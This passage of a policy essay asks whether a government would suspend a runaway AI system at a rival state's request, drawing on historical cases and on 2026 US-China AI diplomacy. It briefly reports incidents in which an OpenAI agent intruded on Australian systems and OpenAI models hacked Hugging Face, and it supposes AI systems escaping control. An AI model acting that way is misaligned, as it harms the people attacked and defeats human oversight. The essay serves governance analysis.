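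President Joe Biden raised ransomware with President Vladimir Putin at their Geneva summit in June 2021. In a call on 9 July, he told Putin that the United States expected Russia to act once it had enough information about attackers on Russian soil. This expectation closely matched the UN norm on responding to requests about attacks on critical infrastructure. Biden also told reporters that the United States might attack the hackers' servers itself. Although this pressure was public, officials from the two countries exchanged names and evidence privately.

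Before the summit, Putin had suggested that the two countries could hand over cybercriminals to each other. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so the offer was more limited than it sounded, but it let him present cooperation as a bargain between equals.

On 14 January 2022 Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, announced that it had searched 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members of the group and seized more than 426 million roubles and 20 expensive cars. It said openly that it had acted on an appeal from the American authorities. Television showed officers forcing suspects to the floor, which made the state look powerful rather than obedient. No visible nationalist backlash followed.

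The FSB's openness suggests that admitting to a foreign request doesn't always damage an authoritarian government, but Russia gave up very little. REvil had gone offline in July 2021, a foreign operation had disrupted its servers again that autumn, and the suspects remained under Russian control. B's leader might find it easy to admit to an American request that only required arresting a few unpopular criminals, but cutting the power to a valuable AI system would be a much larger concession.

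The date suggests another motive, because talks between Russia and Western governments over Ukraine and NATO had ended the day before without a breakthrough. Russia may have meant the arrests to remind the West what cooperation could offer, or what it would lose in a confrontation. The Kremlin denied any connection. A third possibility is that Russian investigators had finished a case they had been preparing since the summer. Nobody outside the Russian government can say how much each of these factors mattered.

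The cooperation soon ended. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and in April a senior Russian security official said that the United States had closed the two countries' channel on cybersecurity. The newspaper *Kommersant* reported in May that the ransomware case had stalled because American evidence had stopped arriving. Prosecutors went ahead mainly with charges over stolen bank card data. A court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison in October 2024. Four others received five-year sentences in June 2025, but the court released them because of the time they had already spent in custody.

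A shutdown that depends on good relations could be equally fragile. B might cut the power in January and restore it in March over an unrelated quarrel with A. While the shutdown lasted, A would therefore need to protect its own computers. Both sides would also benefit from keeping their technical channel separate from the rest of their diplomacy.

### The pandemic texts and an imaginary power to order lockdowns

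In the last case, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) were writing rules for future emergencies, and no government was demanding that another stop anything. Governments that wanted an agreed procedure for AI shutdowns would also have to write rules in advance.

In June 2024, the World Health Organization's member states amended the International Health Regulations, which already bound nearly every state. The amendments created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and required each country to designate a national authority to carry out the rules. In May 2025, the member states adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on preparing for outbreaks and sharing vaccines, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions.

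The drafters had tried to prevent objections about sovereignty. The agreement gives the WHO's staff no authority "to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies, or to impose lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. The amended regulations still define the organisation's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice.

Opponents called the texts a loss of sovereignty anyway. All 49 Republican senators urged Biden in May 2024 not to support them. Slovak Prime Minister Robert Fico, a critic of COVID-19 policies, had his government force a vote on the agreement instead of letting it pass by consensus. Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran were among the countries that abstained.

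President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his government withdrew from the negotiations. On 18 July the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., formally rejected the 2024 amendments. The government said the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, replied that the organisation had no such power.

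The rejection came after the United States had itself proposed changes to the regulations in January 2022, under Biden. A commitment by one government may therefore give the next government little protection, especially if the new leader won office partly by attacking it. So a rule on AI shutdowns would be more dependable if B's main opposition party had also supported it.

Amendments to the regulations bind each member automatically unless it rejects them by a deadline, which gave opponents a date to rally around. American officials warned that this rule would apply to the United States even though it was leaving. The procedure brings in governments that would never get around to ratifying a treaty, but it also lets critics say that foreigners will bind their country unless its leader acts.

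The dispute was about much more than sovereignty. Many Americans were angry about lockdowns and vaccine mandates during COVID-19, although their own federal and state governments had imposed them. Trump had accused the WHO since 2020 of favouring China, and Kennedy distrusted much of the public health establishment. Perhaps no wording would have satisfied them. Most governments accepted both texts, so the disclaimers may have reassured officials in other countries.

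An agreement on AI shutdowns would be harder to defend if it gave an international body the power to order one, because critics could accurately cite that power. If the agreement left the decision to national authorities, B's leader could truthfully deny that foreigners were in charge, but some opponents would still say they were.

### The cases side by side

The table separates the two halves of the Cuban and Iranian cases, because the form of the request changed during each.

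| Case | Form of request | Publicity | Prior commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Demand from a rival, with a threat of force | Public | Soviet support for Cuba | Withdrawal, in return for a public pledge and a secret promise |
| American missiles in Turkey, 1962 | Demand from a rival, met as part of a reciprocal trade | Public demand, secret promise | Agreement with Turkey to station them | Withdrawal by April 1963 |
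| Iran, 2003–2005 | Negotiated agreement with three European states | Public | No specific duty to stop enriching | Partial suspension, then a restart |
| Iran, 2006 | Multilateral order | Public | General duty to obey the Security Council | Refusal |
| China and CFC-11, 2018–2021 | Foreign measurements and pressure under a treaty | Public | Specific ban on production since 2010 | Stricter enforcement and lower emissions |
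| Russia and REvil, 2021–2022 | Request from a rival | Public pressure, private evidence | Voluntary UN norms | Arrests, then an end to cooperation |
| WHO texts, 2024–2025 | Multilateral rules with no specific request | Public | WHO membership, which the United States was ending | Wide acceptance, but American rejection of the amendments |

A specific prior commitment looks more useful than a general one. China had accepted a ban on the gas its factories were making, so officials could enforce the ban without inventing a new principle. Iran had a general duty to obey the Security Council but had never agreed to give up enrichment, and its leaders could cite a treaty right to nuclear energy against the Council's order to stop. If B had accepted a rule on suspending runaway AI systems, its position would be closer to China's.

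However, the value of what each government was asked to give up explains the results almost as well. The Jupiters were obsolete, the Chinese factories were illegal and the REvil hackers were expendable, whereas Iran's leaders treated enrichment as a national achievement. Publicity explains less, since China and Russia both acted after open foreign pressure, while Kennedy insisted on secrecy even though he planned to remove the missiles anyway.

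Five cases can disprove a simple rule, because one exception is enough. Khrushchev's withdrawal shows that a leader may yield to a rival's public demand. Iran's refusal shows that a nearly unanimous Security Council order may fail. The pandemic texts show that disclaiming a power does not stop opponents from claiming that the text grants it. But the cases can't show how often any of these things happen, because there are only five and they were chosen for their prominence and relevance.

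These cases also can't isolate the effect of a request's form. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Kennedy's secret promise was important to Khrushchev. If it was, Khrushchev was perhaps 90% likely to withdraw. If it wasn't, the threat of war might still have made him 70% likely to withdraw. Learning that he withdrew should then raise the estimate only from 50% to 56%.

The record is probably also missing requests that governments accepted in private. The Cordier plan stayed secret for 25 years, and some of these requests might never become known. The known cases may therefore overrepresent public failures.

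The five cases give little guidance on speed, because B's leader would have hours to respond. Khrushchev, the fastest to respond, took six days to give way after Kennedy's speech.

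## Government statements and agreements on outside control of AI

Two months after rejecting the World Health Organization's amendments, the American government raised the same objection about AI. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". If B were the United States, a nationalist critic could therefore quote many official statements against a shutdown, as a critic could in China or Russia.

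### American and Pakistani objections

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while many American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The panel assesses evidence and can't order a government to do anything, so the American objection evidently extends to UN bodies that only give advice.

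President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). But his government does not oppose every international check. In his 2025 speech to the Assembly, he offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system.

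The administration's motives are open to interpretation. It may oppose common limits on AI because American companies lead the field, so such limits might restrict the United States more than most countries. It may also be attacking the UN to please the president's supporters, many of whom distrust it. Either motive could explain the speeches, but only the second suggests that an American president would lose support at home for agreeing to a reasonable request.

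Trump and the Chinese leadership have both dismissed warnings about AI as attempts to help the rival country. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of the most advanced systems. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. A shutdown request would rest on a similar warning, and it would come directly from the rival government.

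Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that retaining human judgment and control over AI was the top priority. In the same session, Pakistan also warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a thinly veiled attack on American limits on chip exports.

A country that depends on imported chips might fear that a temporary shutdown of its one large data centre would become permanent. An agreement could address that fear with a fixed restart date and replacement computing power. Neither would do much to satisfy an American critic who objects to foreigners having any say.

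### One agreement, two announcements

Despite these speeches, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day.

The American and Chinese passages quoted by ChinaTechNews match almost clause for clause. In both, the governments establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and agree to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text refers to a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The next exchange is due *by* November in the American text and *in* November in the Chinese one.

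*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the English announcement from Xinhua, China's state news agency, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout (*Urgent*, 2026). Chinese officials may have accepted Trump's term during the talks and ignored it at home, or the White House may have overstated what they had accepted. Either way, each government could describe the deal in its own words, as both did with the American letter after the 2001 plane collision.

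Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but many people use it to mean a system far more capable than any human. In an emergency, if the runaway system in B were an ordinary commercial model, an official who wanted to delay could argue that the American wording did not cover it.

These were parallel statements, and neither government has published a signed text on AI. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The two militaries were due to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to the Chinese statement quoted by ABC News. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow also began with a memorandum, signed in June 1963, whose annex specified the circuits and equipment.

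### What the channel covers

Very little is public about how the incident channel will work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). By 17 November the two governments had not said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

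Nothing published mentions suspending an AI system. Bessent described a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving "its" models. This seems to mean that each government would report on its own systems, so B would warn A if something escaped from B's data centre. In the scenario here, A notices first and wants B to act. A could presumably use the same channel to ask, but B has not publicly promised to answer or to cut the power.

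An alert without an agreed response could make things worse. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack, as some players did in the American crisis exercise involving the Los Angeles cyberattack.

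Stan quotes Kratsios as saying soon after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A request that B is free to refuse would probably be compatible with this position, but a procedure that obliged the United States to suspend a system would not.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The two governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Linking AI to trade makes it easier to exchange concessions, but it may also tempt a government asked to shut down AI systems to demand lower tariffs or better chips first.

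Bessent gave a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November, saying the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects, although a Chinese spokesperson had said in late September that China was willing to continue the exchanges (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

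Neither government appears to have published any results from a separate November round, but Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong rules that tried to control and suppress AI. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These remarks could be consistent if the rules are very light, but that will remain unclear unless the two governments publish any.

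### Human control of weapons

The United States and China have gone furthest on military AI, where each leader promises to control his own forces. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and in their summaries of the meeting both governments affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These, too, were parallel statements with no way to check compliance.

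The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is broader but even less formal. In a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Only the first description clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

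The United States and China had recently declined to endorse a similar multilateral declaration on military AI, which 35 governments endorsed at a summit in Spain in February 2026. Their leaders may find it easier to promise restraint to each other than to accept a document that others have drafted, but this is an inference from only two events, and the wording of the two texts also differed.

Neither promise requires a government to suspend an AI system at another government's request. But if a military system in B began acting without orders, A could say that B's leader had already promised to keep humans in control. The leader could then present the shutdown as keeping B's own promise, which should be easier to defend than obeying A.

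The military understanding did little to reduce the rivalry between the United States and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. In the experiments on trade and technology, restrictions of this kind made Chinese respondents less willing to cooperate. Bessent defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models.

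### Who has joined the multilateral efforts

At the Security Council session on 23 September 2026, company executives asked governments for more rules than the American government wanted. Amodei said that no leader, company or country could manage AI alone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. The session appears to have ended without a resolution, so it created no obligations.

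China has meanwhile built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Roytburg reports that it began in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them major Western democracies, and describes it as a way to share AI with the developing world. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai that month. The two figures may differ only because one includes China.

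If B belonged to this organisation, it might accept a warning from the organisation more easily than one from the United States. But Americans would probably distrust a request from a body that China founded.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on 30 November that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

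The compact is still a proposal, so no government has joined it. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States has already asked it not to govern AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements inside the British government as obstacles. Burnham's September speech to the UN showed how hard it will be to satisfy everyone, as he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States while promoting global rules that Trump rejects (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

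In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in declining to endorse the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which China, France and India supported. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It now plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That delay could weaken its position, because other governments can ask why they should accept safeguards that Britain has not yet written into law.

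Two earlier texts involved more of the major powers. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the United States and China both supported, recognised the risk of losing control of advanced AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. It requires each party to consider whether to pause or ban certain uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides this for itself, and the convention largely exempts national security.

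| Text or body | Form | Who is in | Who is out | What it provides on suspending a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Joint declaration, not binding | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Russia | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed treaty | Signatories include the United States, Britain and the EU | China and Russia | Each party considers pausing or banning certain uses |
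| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Parallel statements | United States and China | All others | Human control of nuclear decisions only |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Parallel statements | United States and China | All others | Nothing published |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Oral accounts by American officials | United States and China | All others | Human involvement in military decisions only |
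| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Signed agreement | 29 countries | Major Western democracies | No known procedure |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Nobody yet | – | Human intervention, but no known procedure between states |

### Has any government asked for a shutdown?

No government is publicly known to have asked another to shut down an AI system, though a private request could have stayed secret.

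Two incidents in 2026 might have led a foreign government to request a shutdown. After the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia, the prime minister complained to the company rather than to the American government. That same summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team then used an open model from China. No foreign government seems to have asked the United States to switch off OpenAI's models, and other governments had less reason to intervene over Hugging Face because it is also an American company.

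Governments that object to a foreign AI service have usually dealt with the company or blocked the service at home. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 and ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Both services kept running in other countries, so no foreign leader had to decide whether to shut one down at Italy's request.

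This suggests that A could also ask the company that runs the system to shut it down. A company can admit to a technical fault without anyone calling it a national surrender, and a company with large sales in A has a commercial reason to cooperate. But a Chinese company would be unlikely to shut down an important system at the request of the United States without consulting its government, and an American company might be just as cautious about a Chinese request. B's leader would then face the same decision with less time to make it.

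### Agreeing before the emergency

Amodei proposed that the Security Council start with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check one another's promises, and finally a global alert system. The American-Chinese channel starts with alerts. It may produce them before the two governments have agreed on what to forbid or how to check compliance, but it could also begin work much sooner.

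One way to settle who may demand a shutdown is advance consent, in which a state agrees by treaty to suspend an AI system under specified conditions. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of another, which has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can block an abusive request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Inspectors must also limit what they see, to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

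If a government consented in advance, refusing later would break a promise, as in the Chinese peacekeeping experiment. But no government is known to have used its right to a challenge inspection, perhaps because accusing another state is too provocative or because members fear retaliation. The procedure is also slow, since inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving before they can enter the site.

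The strongest objection is that governments would probably want a national security exemption, and their most valuable AI systems would be the most likely to qualify. The 1998 US law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If country A kept such an exemption for AI, nationalists in country B could fairly say that the rule was meant for everyone except A.

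Mutual pledges would require less of governments than accepting outside control. The United States and the Soviet Union made such pledges in a September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. In such an incident, the country that owned the weapon would make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. The agreement did not allow either side to send in its own people or give the other orders.

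A similar agreement on AI could oblige each government to report a runaway system on its territory and do everything possible to contain it. If country A then asked country B to shut down such a system, B's leader would be keeping a promise that A had also made, and B's own engineers would do the work. The agreement would fit both the American insistence on dialogue without global governance and the Chinese and Russian insistence on equality. The Shenzhen understanding already has a similar structure, because each leader promises to keep control of his own forces.

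But each government would decide for itself whether the pledge applied to its own case. A nuclear weapon has a known owner, and a government can usually tell whether it has lost one. B could honestly deny that its AI system is out of control, or call it a private company's problem. A pledge would therefore be most helpful to a leader who believes A's warning and fears the reaction at home, and much less likely to persuade one who doubts the evidence.

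At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries proposed that national AI safety authorities agree on incident reporting, warning thresholds and contingency plans. A neutral international team of technical experts could test the requesting country's evidence against those thresholds and publish its finding. The government that received the request would still decide what to do.

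The body would have to avoid false alarms, which is hard when real emergencies are rare. Suppose it examines 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are real. If it confirms 9 of the real ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the other 990, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and only 9 of its 59 confirmed warnings, or about 15%, would be real. A stricter test might wrongly confirm only 5 warnings but miss 3 of the 10 real ones. Leaders who had defended several pointless shutdowns at home would soon stop listening to it, so the body might do better to request a few hours' isolation from the internet before requesting a full shutdown.

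The team's staff would need access to company and government secrets, and the two largest AI powers would have to agree on whom to appoint. The United States voted against a panel that only assesses evidence, so Kratsios could call even an advisory team a step towards global governance. Pakistan and its partners would want a guarantee that the team could not keep poorer countries from using AI.

Delangue testified that Hugging Face used one AI system to defend itself against another. A broad suspension could therefore switch off the tools that hospitals and companies were using to protect themselves. An emergency rule would have to name the system to be suspended and leave others running, which is difficult if the runaway copies and the defensive tools use the same published model.
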